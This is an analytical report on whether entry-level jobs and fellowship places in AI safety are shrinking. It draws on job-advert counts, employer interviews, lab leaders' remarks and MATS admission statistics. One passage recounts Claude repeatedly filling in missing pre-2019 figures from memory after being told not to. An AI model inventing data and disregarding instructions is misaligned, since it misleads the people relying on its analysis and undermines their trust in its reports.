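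The 6% is also only four of 69 roles. If these jobs were a random sample of all safety jobs, the true share could be from about 2% to 14% (a 95% confidence interval). But three employers account for 74% of the sample. *Coverage roster* (AIS Hiring Snapshot, 2026) lists 24 roles at Goodfire, a start-up that studies the inner workings of AI models, 15 at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and 12 at Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. METR has three. Redwood Research is one of four organisations left out so far because the software couldn't read their job pages. The count also includes jobs such as chief of staff, so 6% isn't the share of research jobs that beginners could get.

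The unclassified titles are a bigger problem than the sample size. About half of the roles, at least 33, had neither a junior nor a senior marker in the title. If employers accepted beginners for a third of those 33, the share of roles open to beginners would be 22% instead of 6%.

Counting on a single day also over-represents adverts that stay up for a long time. If an organisation posts equal numbers of junior and senior adverts over a year, but takes the junior ones down after two weeks and the senior ones after eight, only a fifth of its open adverts on an average day would be junior. Hiring managers told Orosz that they struggled to find suitable senior engineers, so senior adverts may well stay up longer. A fellowship that accepts applications for only a few weeks a year could be missing from the count altogether.

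Figures for a single date can't show a fall, although the anonymous compiler calls the result an "entry-level cliff". The method page does describe it as "not yet a trend", and no later snapshot seems to have appeared.

The compiler also checked Anthropic's public job board, separately because most of the jobs there aren't in safety, and found a nearly identical early-career share. The compiler takes this as a sign of a field-wide pattern in AI safety, but it may just as well reflect technical hiring generally, since Indeed classed only 4.5% of all software adverts as entry-level in early 2026. One vendor found even lower shares at AI start-ups. Fast AI Startup Jobs' *We Analyzed 35,000 AI Startup Job Listings. Only 1.3% Are Entry-Level* (2026) counts 458 entry-level roles out of 35,450 for the spring, and its *Entry-Level AI Startup Jobs in August 2026* counts 325 out of 28,414, though by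 a different method.

### Three years of adverts on one job board

The best evidence of change over time comes from the 80,000 Hours job board, which is for people who want to work on the world's most pressing problems. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025) reports an average of 63 AI-related adverts a month in 2023 and 105 in 2024. Most were for people the board classes as junior (one to four years of experience) or mid-career (five to nine years), and adverts at these two levels also grew the most. Fewer were at entry level, and 80,000 Hours advises complete beginners to build skills and experience elsewhere first.

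So beginners had few adverts to choose from even when AI could do very little of a junior researcher's work, which means AI probably didn't cause the shortage at that time. It could still have made the shortage worse since. The growth in junior adverts is harder to interpret because people with one year of experience and people with four are in the same group, and only those with one year would be entry-level by the two-year limit.

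The board isn't a neutral record of the market, because its staff choose jobs that they think could help reduce the largest risks from AI, and they know nonprofits better than companies or governments. They have also become better at finding these jobs, so some of the growth may come from a more thorough search.

The total number of adverts seems to have kept growing. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI safety* (Zurek, 2026) covers the board's AI safety and security adverts from March 2023 to March 2026. If that count includes the same kinds of job as the earlier one, the board carried roughly 120 adverts a month from January 2025 onwards. But Zurek didn't look at how experience levels changed, so junior adverts may have grown more slowly than the rest or fallen.

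Leadership titles such as "Head", "Director" and "Chief" appeared in just under 10% of these adverts. AIS Hiring Snapshot's figure is much higher, at 46%, at least partly because it also counts words such as "senior", "staff" and "manager".

Zurek mainly studied skills. The board's staff tag each advert with the most important skills, and research was the most common tag, on 43% of adverts. At AI labs, 49% of the 645 adverts had the information security tag and only 37% had the research tag. The research tag was more common at nonprofits (47%) and universities (86%). Someone who has just finished a research fellowship may therefore be a poor match for many of the safety-related jobs that labs advertise, whatever experience those jobs require.

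### The research share of lab adverts

Research roles are a small share of the jobs frontier labs advertise. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that in early March 2026 research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Sales and related work had become the largest category at both, growing over the previous year from 17% to 31% of open roles at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI.

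Anthropic could be advertising more research jobs than before even if research makes up a smaller share of its adverts. Adverts outside sales fell from 83% to 69% of the total. If research stayed at a constant share of those adverts, it would have fallen from about 14.4% to 12% of all adverts purely because sales grew. The number of research adverts would still have risen if the total grew by more than about 20%, and it probably grew by much more, since Anthropic tripled its staff within a year. Denain and Hutcheson don't give the earlier research share, so it may not have fallen at all.

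The absolute numbers are modest, though. Denain and Hutcheson report that 21 chip-related roles made up 3% of OpenAI's adverts, which implies about 700 adverts in total, about 50 of them in research. They don't separate safety research from work on making models more capable, or break the adverts down by seniority.

### Years of experience on safety teams

Of ten recent adverts for technical jobs on safety teams at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six ask for a specific number of years of experience. The main requirement in each of those six is at least three years. The ten adverts aren't a representative sample.

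Google DeepMind asks for the fewest years of experience. Its *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* advert (2026) requires at least three years in software development, machine-learning engineering or machine-learning research. Someone who has just finished a machine-learning doctorate might qualify if Google counts the doctorate as experience. *Research Engineer, Safety Oversight, DeepMind* (2026) requires at least three years building and shipping technical products, and *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Mitigations, DeepMind* (2026) requires at least five in software development.

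In its July 2026 advert for the oversight job, Google DeepMind also prefers people with three years' experience of writing code and running experiments with coding agents. Coding agents were barely usable in July 2023, so hardly anyone can have that experience, and applicants probably shouldn't take every number in an advert literally.

Anthropic asks for much more experience for some engineering jobs. Its *Research Engineer, Interpretability* advert, for a team that studies how trained models work internally, suggests five to ten or more years of building software. It requires no research experience, because the team needs people who can build and run its computing systems. A mid-career engineer with no background in AI safety would fit this job better than a new graduate who has published an interpretability paper.

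Adverts that don't specify years of experience can be just as demanding. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment* advert describes a suitable candidate as having a PhD or equivalent research experience. Applicants for OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* need no background in safety but must be able to take an ambiguous project from start to finish. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Safeguards Labs* advert, for a team that develops new ways to detect and prevent misuse, calls for a track record of leading research projects independently. A beginner could in principle meet the last two requirements, but few people can demonstrate such independence without having done a substantial research project.

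Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* advert is the closest of the ten to ordinary alignment research, and may also be the most accessible. It lists "significant" engineering experience, some experience contributing to empirical AI research and some familiarity with technical safety research. A fellowship could provide the last two. "Significant" is vague enough that Anthropic could accept a very strong recent graduate or turn down someone with four years in a software job. The salary range of $350,000 to $500,000 suggests that Anthropic isn't mainly looking for beginners, though the highest-paying labs may offer beginners a lot too.

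### Adverts that change while the job stays the same

Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* advert (2026), posted at the end of June, lists the same qualifications as what appears to be an earlier version. Yet the junior share of Anthropic's technical hires fell sharply between early 2025 and 2026. Either alignment hiring was an exception to this decline, or the company became more selective without changing the advert.

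Employers can change a job's title while keeping its duties nearly the same, as Anthropic did with *Software Engineer, Safeguards*. An earlier version of the advert suggested five to ten or more years of experience. By July 2026, Anthropic had renamed the job *Staff+ Software Engineer, Safeguards* (2026) and moved the years of experience, now eight or more, to a list of optional strengths. At many technology companies, "staff" is a level above senior.

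The Safeguards Labs job also appears under a second title, *Research Engineer (Senior Staff+), Safeguards Labs* (2026), with almost identical text and the same salary range of $350,000 to $850,000. AIS Hiring Snapshot's title rule would put the old version in the unclassified group and the new one in the senior group, although the job was senior under either title. If more employers start putting levels in job titles, a count of senior titles will rise even if they hire the same people as before.

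### Jobs that never appear, and requirements that bend

80,000 Hours often hears from employers who want people with many years or even decades of experience, but who may not advertise those jobs publicly. AIS Hiring Snapshot argues that its figures therefore understate how hard it is for beginners to get in. However, unadvertised senior jobs mean only that juniors make up a smaller share of all hiring than the adverts suggest. They don't reduce the number of junior jobs. Employers can also fill junior jobs without an advert, for instance by keeping on a fellow, which would make the market look worse for beginners than it is.

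The number of adverts is also a poor measure of the number of jobs. Denain and Hutcheson point out that one "Research Engineer" advert may lead to one hire, ten or none. Anthropic's alignment advert covers seven research areas, from overseeing highly capable models to model welfare, and asks applicants which teams they would like to join. Farquhar and Shah (2026) announced several openings across Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, with one application page for the United States and another for the UK. These would count as two adverts whether the team hired two people or 20. Zurek doubts that repeated adverts and adverts for several hires greatly affect the results on skills. That is reasonable for a comparison of skills across thousands of adverts, but a few broad adverts could easily distort a count of 69.

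Timing can also hide jobs. When the same DeepMind team recruited in early 2025, Shah (2025) said in *AGI safety and alignment Google DeepMind is hiring* that the team would probably not hold another public round that year and would also use the applications for later hiring. Someone who searched for the team's adverts that summer might have found none, even though the team still planned to hire.

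Employers may also hire people who don't meet the stated requirements. Anthropic encourages people to apply even if they lack some of the qualifications, and says in several adverts that the years of experience required depend on the job's internal level. Shah wrote that applicants "often overestimate what we are looking for". The team didn't expect a PhD for engineering roles, and for research scientists it accepted comparable research skill instead.

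Farquhar and Shah likewise say that some roles depend more on engineering skill than on research experience. They mostly care how productive someone is with strong coding agents. Applicants may use these agents in every engineering interview, and Farquhar and Shah expect most of those who choose not to will fail. This could help a beginner who works well with agents. But Google's formal advert for the team still has the three-year minimum, and it is unclear how often recruiters make exceptions.

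At Anthropic, exceptions for people with very little experience seem to be rare, at least among the engineers in Cuadros's LinkedIn sample.

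## What hiring managers and lab leaders say about junior hires

Job adverts rarely explain why employers want what they ask for. In interviews with MATS, AI safety employers mostly blamed limited junior hiring on a shortage of senior researchers who could supervise beginners, and said AI was making the problem worse. Leaders at Anthropic emphasized AI itself more, because they think it makes experience much more valuable. But they have said the company still hires juniors, contrary to at least one headline.

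### The MATS interviews

In late 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS Research, which runs the MATS fellowship. The interviewees came from labs, nonprofits, safety companies, think tanks, funders and government bodies. MATS picked the organisations using its own knowledge of the field, and most of the interviews were about technical work.

Teichman describes the study as a synthesis of impressions and rarely reports how many interviewees held a given view, so a statement about what "organisations" want could reflect five of them or 20.

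MATS also has a stake in the findings, since it trains junior researchers and ends the report with an appeal for donations. It benefits from the conclusion that employers value fellowships and mentors' references. Its conclusion that employers can't absorb all the juniors is easier to believe, because it is less convenient for an organisation that took 120 fellows in one summer.

### Why a shortage of supervisors makes employers picky

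According to the interviewees, many talented juniors are entering AI safety, but each senior researcher can mentor only a few before the quality of supervision drops. An organisation may therefore have the money to hire more juniors but nobody to supervise them, so it hires people who need little supervision. Most of those are experienced researchers who can choose their own projects.

A CV or an interview reveals little about how much help someone will need, so employers rely most on having worked with a candidate or on a recommendation from a trusted colleague who has. Employers discount ordinary academic references because "every professor says their students are brilliant". Fellowships help because a mentor can watch someone work for months, though some employers told Teichman that even three months was often too short. A fellow may do well only because the mentor is supervising closely.

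The shortage of supervisors is a plausible reason for this pickiness, but any employer with hundreds of applicants can wait for someone who needs no training. The Pragmatic Engineer, Gergely Orosz's newsletter, describes similar behaviour in the wider technology industry, where managers hold out for the "perfect candidate" and referrals seem to be the only consistent way to get interviews. In AI safety, the number of applicants may matter as much as the lack of supervisors, and interviews with employers can't separate the two effects.

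The best support from outside MATS is research by BlueDot Impact, which *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites as confirming the need for more senior researchers. The overview also says that research managers are particularly hard to find, and don't have to be great researchers to be good managers. If so, organisations could relieve some of the shortage by hiring experienced managers from other fields.

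Some experienced people are already trying to move into AI safety. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 of them and with seven organisation leaders and recruitment specialists. Experienced hires could help or hurt beginners, since a manager could supervise several juniors but an engineer might take a job that a junior would otherwise have got.

A shortage of supervisors keeps the number of junior places from growing as more people apply. The interviews are therefore better evidence of worse odds and a higher bar for applicants than of a fall in the number of junior jobs.

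### What a junior costs in a senior's time

An invented example shows how AI could turn a useful junior into a net loss. The calculation is

net gain = junior's output − (share of senior's time used × senior's output)

Suppose a senior researcher produces 40 units of work a month. A junior produces 10 but takes up 20% of the senior's time, which reduces the senior's output by eight, so hiring the junior adds two units overall. If AI agents then let the senior produce 60, losing the same 20% reduces the senior's output by 12, and hiring the junior lowers total output by two. The junior is as good as before, but the senior could now get more done in the time the junior takes up.

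The result changes if AI also helps the junior.

| | Senior's output | Share of time used | Junior's output | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 40 | 20% | 10 | +2 |
| Agents help only the senior | 60 | 20% | 10 | −2 |
| Agents help both equally | 60 | 20% | 15 | +3 |
| Agents help only the senior, but also answer half the junior's questions | 60 | 10% | 10 | +4 |

In this example, hiring the junior becomes a loss only once the senior's output rises by more than 25%, to over 50 units, while the junior's stays the same. If AI speeds both of them up by the same percentage, hiring the junior becomes more worthwhile.

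Teichman's interviewees thought AI helped seniors much more than juniors. They said experienced engineers notice and correct an agent's bad designs, while juniors often accept the code as it is, and someone has to rewrite it later. That would put their teams in the second row of the table or worse, since rewriting takes up more of the senior's time. But controlled trials don't show that seniors gain more, and most of the older trials found that juniors do. Managers see many more real projects than a trial includes, though they may also remember the worst code most clearly.

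Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said in Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer* that new staff at Anthropic ask Claude their questions about the code, expenses and holidays. Those questions are easy, but a beginner in research also needs someone to say when an experiment isn't worth running, and that may take up most of a supervisor's time.

The example also helps explain why employers care so much about independence. If the senior produces 60 units, a fast junior who produces 15 but needs 20% of the senior's time adds only 3, because the senior loses 12. A slower junior who produces 8 but needs 5% of the senior's time adds 5. An employer who judged them only on a coding test would probably choose the faster junior, who adds less.

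Even with an endless list of experiments to run, a safety team could be right to turn down a junior candidate if supervising them would take a senior researcher away from more productive work.

### Headcount limits and internal hires

More supervisors wouldn't lead to more junior hires everywhere. Some larger, well-established organisations told Teichman that internal headcount rules stopped them from growing even when they clearly had the capacity. Such a team might be unable to hire a good junior candidate even if a senior researcher had time to supervise them. Teichman doesn't say which organisations these were or how many.

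Frontier labs also divide their safety work into research and production. Researchers test new ideas, and production engineers build the ones that work into the models people use. Production work is hard because a change that makes a model refuse more harmful requests can also make it worse at coding or following instructions. Nobody can really practise this outside a lab, and it takes software skills that people usually develop over years in industry.

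Labs fill these production safety jobs largely with engineers they already employ, so someone finishing an outside fellowship can't get many of them. Fellows have a better chance of a research job, especially if they specialise in something the lab needs, such as evaluating language models. For a beginner with strong programming skills, an ordinary engineering job at a lab might be a slower but more realistic way into production safety work.

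### Iterators, connectors and amplifiers

MATS sorts researchers into three types, which it introduced in a May 2024 report by yams (a pseudonym), Jones and colleagues. Iterators run experiments quickly and use each result to choose the next one. Connectors come up with new research directions by linking theory to experiments. Amplifiers know enough to do research but are most useful managing people and projects or communicating results. The types describe strengths rather than seniority, so a beginner can be any of them.

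The 2024 report drew on 31 anonymous interviews from that winter and spring. Some of the answers had changed by late 2025.

| Type | Demand in early 2024 | Demand in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Iterator | First choice at labs and small organisations | Still strong, but employers expect AI to do much of this work |
| Connector | Low, except for people with a strong record | Most technical organisations expect it to rise within two years |
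| Amplifier | High at organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Growing |

The strong demand for iterators is the most encouraging finding for beginners in either set of interviews. yams and colleagues wrote that even inexperienced iterators could contribute a lot to a team with many experiments to run. Small organisations wanted some experience, but not necessarily much. A good iterator becomes useful relatively quickly, whereas a connector may spend years developing ideas before any are worth pursuing.

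Labs were already harder to get into in early 2024. Their safety teams most wanted experienced iterators with a strong machine-learning background, and nearly all their jobs required very good software engineering. Coding agents could do little at the time, so they can't be the original reason for this preference, though they may have strengthened it since.

The labs wanted iterators to run a large backlog of experiments, and agents have since become good at that part of research. Teichman's interviewees expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years, while research taste and the ability to direct AI systems would matter more. In a comment below the report, Teichman wrote that labs still want iterators but are starting to look for people who also have some of a connector's originality, or at least "extreme research taste".

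If that forecast is right, it is worse for beginners than the total number of jobs suggests. According to the 2024 report, inexperienced connectors tend not to contribute much, and more aspiring connectors were applying to training programmes than employers wanted. One interviewee complained of too many "idea guys" whose ideas weren't very good. Beginners who can't get hired to run experiments also lose one of the main ways to develop research taste.

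But it is still a forecast. When a reader asked how well the 2024 report had held up, Teichman replied that MATS hadn't formally checked, and that such predictions were "directionally correct, but subject to change". In 2024, interviewees hadn't agreed on what they would need in future. The two sets of interviews may also involve different people and organisations, which could explain some of the apparent change.

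The need for amplifiers, people who can manage projects and staff, seems to be the most consistent finding. About 18 months after the 2024 report, Ryan Kidd of MATS told the podcast Into AI Safety that training more of them was an easy way to build up the field. More amplifiers could eventually help juniors by taking some of the load off senior researchers, but few beginners can apply for the management jobs themselves.

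### What Anthropic's leaders have said

In May 2025, Anthropic's chief product officer, Mike Krieger, said on the Hard Fork episode *The A.I. Jobpocalypse + Building at Anthropic with Mike Krieger* that the company tended to hire engineers with at least a few years of experience (its level IC5 and above). He had "some hesitancy" about hiring below that level, partly because the junior role was likely to change within a few years. He said Anthropic's best engineers had begun using several copies of Claude for tasks they might once have assigned to a new colleague.

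Krieger's other reason, unrelated to AI, was that Anthropic wasn't yet organised enough to run a good internship programme and help newcomers settle in. Safety organisations told MATS something similar, and admitting this doesn't obviously help sell Claude. Krieger also said he would hire less experienced engineers who were extremely good at working with Claude, but that they would still need mentoring to avoid building the wrong thing quickly.

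In early 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said in the Ezra Klein Show episode *How Fast Will A.I. Agents Rip Through the Economy?* that the value of senior people with good judgment was rising, while the value of juniors was "a bit more dubious". He added that there were still certain roles for younger people, and that those who had spent years experimenting with AI were excellent hires. He also confirmed that Anthropic had more software engineers than two years earlier.

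By June, Clark was calling Anthropic's hiring pattern a "barbell", with the company hiring more senior people at one end and young people fluent in AI at the other. Of the young hires, he said that "some teams are hiring slightly fewer of them than before" (Odd Lots podcast, transcribed in The Transcript Desk's *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier*).

Clark told the magazine Reason, "We're hiring more people with lots and lots of experience than we did before." The Decoder quotes him in *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*, a headline that implies junior hiring has stopped. The article adds its own claim that companies are skipping entry-level hires, but none of its quotes from Clark support that. A growing company can hire more experienced people without turning away juniors.

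Clark's "slightly fewer" probably understates the change, because the junior share of Anthropic's technical hires has fallen by two thirds since early 2025. The company hires far fewer junior people than senior ones.

Clark also described how AI can remove engineering jobs at every level. He had planned to hire engineers first and legal scholars later for a new team on AI and the rule of law. He now hires only the legal scholars, because they can use Claude for much of their engineering.

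Anthropic has also changed how it interviews economists. Peter McCrory, the company's head of economics, said on the same podcast that candidates used to download data and run an analysis live. Anthropic now cares more about whether they can direct a model in a messy situation and judge its work. He recalled a project in which Claude couldn't get data from before 2019 and kept filling in figures from memory, although he had told it several times not to. Spotting that takes a sense of what the numbers should look like, which a good doctoral student might have but many people in their first job won't.

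All these speakers have a commercial interest in saying that one expert with Claude can do the work of a team. They also all work at the same company, which has grown unusually fast, so their reasons may not apply at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or a smaller organisation like METR.

The clearest statement that AI has eliminated junior jobs comes from outside the frontier labs and AI safety. Clara Shih, a former Meta executive, told Platformer that she began taking down entry-level job adverts at Meta because, with agents, she no longer needed the hires. This is one manager's account, and she may have acted too soon. According to the same article, underperforming agents helped derail Meta's plan to cut up to 60% of its workforce.

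### The case for hiring juniors anyway

Cherny expects AI to increase the demand for engineers at some companies and reduce it at others. His own team was "constantly bottlenecked on good engineers" and hiring as quickly as it could. "Good engineers" could mean experienced ones, so the shortage doesn't necessarily help beginners. He told Platformer there were still entry-level jobs for new computer science graduates, but he was much more enthusiastic about them founding start-ups.

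A stronger argument for hiring juniors is that they are the people who later become supervisors. Ezra Klein made a version of it to Clark, saying he hires young journalists partly because they will get better with time. Clark has no firm answer for Anthropic. In June he called it "a real question" how to maintain past levels of early-career hiring.

Hiring a junior can be worthwhile even if she slows the team down at first. In the earlier example, she reduces the team's output by two units a month, or 24 over the first year. If she can then work alone and produce 20 units a month, she makes up the loss in less than two months. Judging her only by the first year would therefore be a mistake, unless agents will be able to do her second-year work by then. That is a real possibility, given that employers expect AI to take over much of an iterator's job within a few years.

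A small safety organisation could also train someone for a year and then lose her to a lab that pays several times as much. The lab would get a capable researcher without using its senior researchers' time to train her. Each employer would then prefer that someone else did the training, even though the whole field is short of senior people. Fellowships solve part of this problem when donors pay for the placements, but the mentors are mostly the same senior researchers whose time is already scarce.

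## Fellowship places, applicants and admission odds

AI safety fellowships offer several times as many places as they did in 2022, but the best-known ones that publish figures reject more than nine in ten applicants. The odds at MATS are far worse than in 2022 because applications have grown much faster than places. Most of that decline came before AI agents could do much research, and it is hard to tell whether the odds have improved or worsened since 2025.

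### The MATS funnel in summer 2026

The most detailed figures come from MATS (2026), a set of 31 analyses of the fellowship's admissions dated 10 May 2026. They are on a separate website from MATS's main one and have no named author. Notes such as "Saved to project memory" suggest that an AI tool wrote at least part of them. Some of the written summaries contradict the tables beside them, so it is safer to rely on the tables. MATS confirms on its main site that the summer 2026 cohort had 120 places, which is consistent with the 126 offers in the analysis, but it doesn't seem to have published the number of applications on that site.

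Applicants first described their background and motivation and chose the research tracks that interested them. A language model screened out those who clearly fell short, then scored the rest on research skills, technical ability and soft skills. People with high enough scores applied to particular mentors, who ranked the candidates they wanted. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the numbers:

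| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the final stage | 804 | 36.5% |
| Invited to a work test or interview | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

The two largest cuts removed 1,187 people after the scoring and another 615 at the mentors' review. Someone who reached the final stage had about a 16% chance of an offer. MATS put the remaining 63 candidates ranked by a mentor on a waiting list, so it could have made about 50% more offers to ranked candidates.

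People who chose the empirical track received 107 of the 126 MATS offers. Their success rate was 6.4%, compared with 3.8% for policy and strategy and 2.2% for compute infrastructure. Applicants could choose several tracks, so some of the 107 may have received offers for other kinds of work. Even so, MATS seems to give most of its places to people interested in the kind of research that agents are getting good at.

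The 5.7% admission rate also averages two groups with quite different odds. About a quarter of the applicants had applied to MATS before. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, mentors ranked 15.2% of them and 6.2% of first-time applicants. If two thirds of the ranked candidates in each group got offers, the same share as overall, the admission rate was about 10% for returning applicants and 4% for first-timers.

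### From one in three to about one in 18

MATS first opened applications to everyone in summer 2022 and, by its own figures, accepted 33% of applicants. Its *Summer 2022* page lists 31 fellows and seven mentors. If nearly everyone offered a place took it, fewer than 100 people applied. By summer 2026, places had grown about fourfold and applications more than twentyfold.

These figures show that the odds of admission fell even though the number of places did not. AI could still have contributed indirectly, for instance if people who couldn't find an ordinary junior technical job applied for fellowships instead. Publicity about AI and its risks could also have attracted more applicants. The admissions data don't include people's reasons for applying, so they can't be used to separate these causes.

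The timing makes it unlikely that AI's ability to do junior research caused most of the fall in the acceptance rate. For winter 2024–25, MATS accepted 77 people from 878 completed applications, fewer than it had hoped to accept. That rate of about 9% was already far below 33%, and coding agents were still weak when people applied for that round.

Whether the odds have fallen since then depends on how one counts applicants. For summer 2025, MATS put its acceptance rate at 4.3% for everyone who entered the first stage and about 7% for those who completed every stage.

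| Who counts as an applicant in 2025 | Summer 2025 | Summer 2026 | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who entered the first stage | 4.3% | 5.7% | Better odds |
| Only those who completed every stage | About 7% | 5.7% | Worse odds |

MATS's *Summer 2025* page lists 98 fellows, which implies about 2,300 first-stage applicants and about 1,400 who completed the application. The 1,400 estimate is consistent with the 1,454 completed applications in MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* The same table lists 2,210 completed applications for summer 2026 (the 2,203 above, plus seven duplicates). On that basis, completed applications grew by about half in a year and the odds of admission got worse.

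But a "completed" application probably took less work in 2026. In the previous round, applicants filled in a general form and then separate ones for the mentors they wanted (yeedrag, 2025, *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*). In summer 2026, people applied to mentors only if they reached the final stage, so many of the 2,203 would have counted as unfinished applicants under the old system. The first-stage figure for 2025 seems the fairer comparison, and it suggests the number of applicants hardly changed while the odds improved a little.

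A third set of figures also shows no steady decline. MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* gives the number of applicants who passed the mentors' bar, by gender. Adding up the groups gives these rates for everyone who stated a gender:

| Cohort | Completed applications | Share who passed the mentors' bar |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | 878 | 9.1% |
| Summer 2025 | 1,454 | 6.6% |
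| Winter 2026 | 1,296 | 9.7% |
| Summer 2026 | 2,210 | 7.8% |

Winter rounds attract fewer applicants and a larger share of them pass, so comparing a winter with the following summer is misleading. The share rose slightly from one winter to the next and from one summer to the next, but both increases could be due to chance. MATS also used an approximate measure of passing for the first two cohorts, and many applicants didn't state a gender. The figures cast doubt on a continuing collapse in the odds, but they don't establish that the odds improved.

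### Places at other fellowships

MATS also added an autumn cohort in 2026, scheduled for 28 September to 4 December. Three cohorts of 120 would make 360 places a year, though the autumn one may be smaller. Applicants also get another chance each year, so more people can eventually get in even if the acceptance rate per round stays the same.

Pivotal's nine-week research fellowship in London grew from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025. Pivotal planned a cohort of about 25 for summer 2026. The 38 may cover more than one cohort, so this isn't necessarily a cut. Pivotal says it usually accepts around 3% of applicants, and that similar programmes accept 1% to 5%.

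The frontier labs have added places too. The Anthropic Fellows Program has had more than 200 participants since early 2025, roughly ten a month. OpenAI announced a pilot Safety Fellowship for outside researchers, engineers and practitioners, running from September 2026 to February 2027. There seem to be no public applicant numbers for either programme. Anthropic accepts applications on a rolling basis and publishes how many fellows it has had, but nobody outside the company can calculate the odds of admission without knowing how many people applied. The lack of figures matters because these fellowships offer some of the most direct contact with frontier labs.

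Zurek's estimate of 2,000 to 2,500 people finishing technical research fellowships in 2026 is hard to reconcile with the low acceptance rates that the best-known programmes report. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* puts many of those rates below 3%. If every programme accepted 3%, 2,000 places would require about 67,000 applications. MATS, one of the best-known fellowships, received about 2,200 in its largest round. The explanation is probably both that the same people apply to many programmes and that a large share of the places are in programmes that are much easier to enter.

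*How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) sorts programmes by how much preparation they expect. It puts MATS and the Anthropic and OpenAI fellowships at the top, and Pivotal, ERA and SPAR one level below. A commenter objected to grouping SPAR with ERA, because part-time, unpaid programmes are very different from competitive, full-time, paid ones. SPAR is remote and part-time, and took about 300 people in one 2025 round, roughly three times as many as MATS. If the estimate of 2,000 to 2,500 includes programmes like SPAR, considerably fewer people than that can live on a fellowship while doing research.

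Applying to several fellowships improves a person's chances, but perhaps not by much. Ten applications with a 4% chance each would give a 34% chance of at least one offer if the results were independent:

1 − 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.34

An applicant's chances at different fellowships aren't independent, because fellowships look for many of the same things. A strong candidate might get several offers, while someone with little relevant experience might apply to ten and have almost no chance at each, so the average acceptance rate is a poor estimate of either person's odds.

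### Whether capacity has kept pace with interest

Pivotal's *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* encourages people not to be put off by low acceptance rates. In the comments, one reader had the impression that fellowships were getting more competitive each year. Pivotal replied that acceptance rates had probably stayed about the same for two years because capacity had grown along with interest, but called this a "rough guess" and gave only its own growth as evidence.

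The growth from 15 to 38 places doesn't show whether the acceptance rate changed, because Pivotal gives no yearly application counts. The rate would have stayed constant only if applications also grew by a factor of about 2.5. At 3.5%, Pivotal would have had about 430 applications for the 15 places and 1,090 for the 38. Its current estimate of around 3% is close enough to 3.5% that rounding could explain the difference.

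Interest is growing elsewhere too. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2026) reports 240 applications, 35% more than the year before, for 14 fellows, an acceptance rate of just under 6%. The rate was the same the year before if the foundation chose about ten fellows then. The fellowship supports doctoral students, so its applicants are further along in their training than many people applying for a three-month placement.

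Pivotal's guess fits the MATS figures reasonably well for the period since late 2024, while the reader's impression fits the longer period since 2022. Neither had applicant counts from the labs, which could lead to a different conclusion about the whole field.

Adding places would help applicants at some fellowships more than at others. In summer 2026, MATS still had candidates left on its ranked waiting list. But *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. For example, a hypothetical programme with 500 applicants and 25 places that judges only 15 applicants good enough would accept 3%, and doubling its places would not change that rate. At such a programme, beginners are held back by the standard they must meet, or by how well the programme can recognise who meets it.

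A rise in applications doesn't necessarily raise that standard. Pivotal replied that the very best applicants had probably become more exceptional, but that the last person admitted had to be about as good as before. Mentors' ratings at MATS offer weak support for this. According to MATS, their average stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 for the four cohorts from summer 2024 to winter 2026. The support is weak because the mentors changed, and mentors who see stronger fellows may expect more of them.

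The number of MATS mentors has grown faster than the number of fellows. MATS had about 4.4 fellows per mentor in summer 2022, 1.7 in summer 2025 and 1.2 in summer 2026. In summer 2025, 115 people applied to be mentors and 57 took part, so the number of volunteers didn't limit the programme. MATS may still have lacked mentors it considered good enough, and a researcher who can supervise one fellow for ten weeks may not have time to train a permanent employee. These figures are consistent with the shortage of supervisors that employers described to MATS, but they suggest that the shortage limits permanent junior jobs more than fellowship places.

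Kidd, of MATS, gives another reason why the field has "a highly elite set of programs and job market". He thinks the field's growth is limited because it lacks strong founders, grantmakers and field-builders (people who run training programmes and recruit newcomers). If he is right, the field could have plenty of good applicants and willing mentors but too few places, because nobody sets up the organisations that would provide them. That shortage would hurt beginners whether or not AI can do their work.

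### Whether fellows are beginners

More fellowship places don't necessarily mean more places for beginners. At MATS, applicants became more highly educated between summer 2024 and winter 2026. The figures for summer 2026 are unreliable:

| Cohort applied to | Doctoral | Master's | Bachelor's | No college | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 20% | 32% | 44% | 2% | 98% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 24% | 34% | 38% | 2% | 98% |
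| Summer 2025 | 27% | 33% | 36% | 2% | 98% |
| Winter 2026 | 28% | 36% | 35% | 2% | 101% |
| Summer 2026 | 8% | 32% | 35% | 0% | 75% |

The summary beside the MATS table describes a growing bachelor's share and a modest fall in the doctoral share, but the figures for the first four cohorts show the opposite. In summer 2026, the doctoral share drops from 28% to 8%, but a quarter of the applicants are missing, probably because the chart leaves out people with no recorded education level. The true doctoral share could be anywhere from 8%, if none of the missing applicants were at doctoral level, to 33%, if all of them were. The table can't show whether the summer 2026 applicants were more or less educated than those before them.

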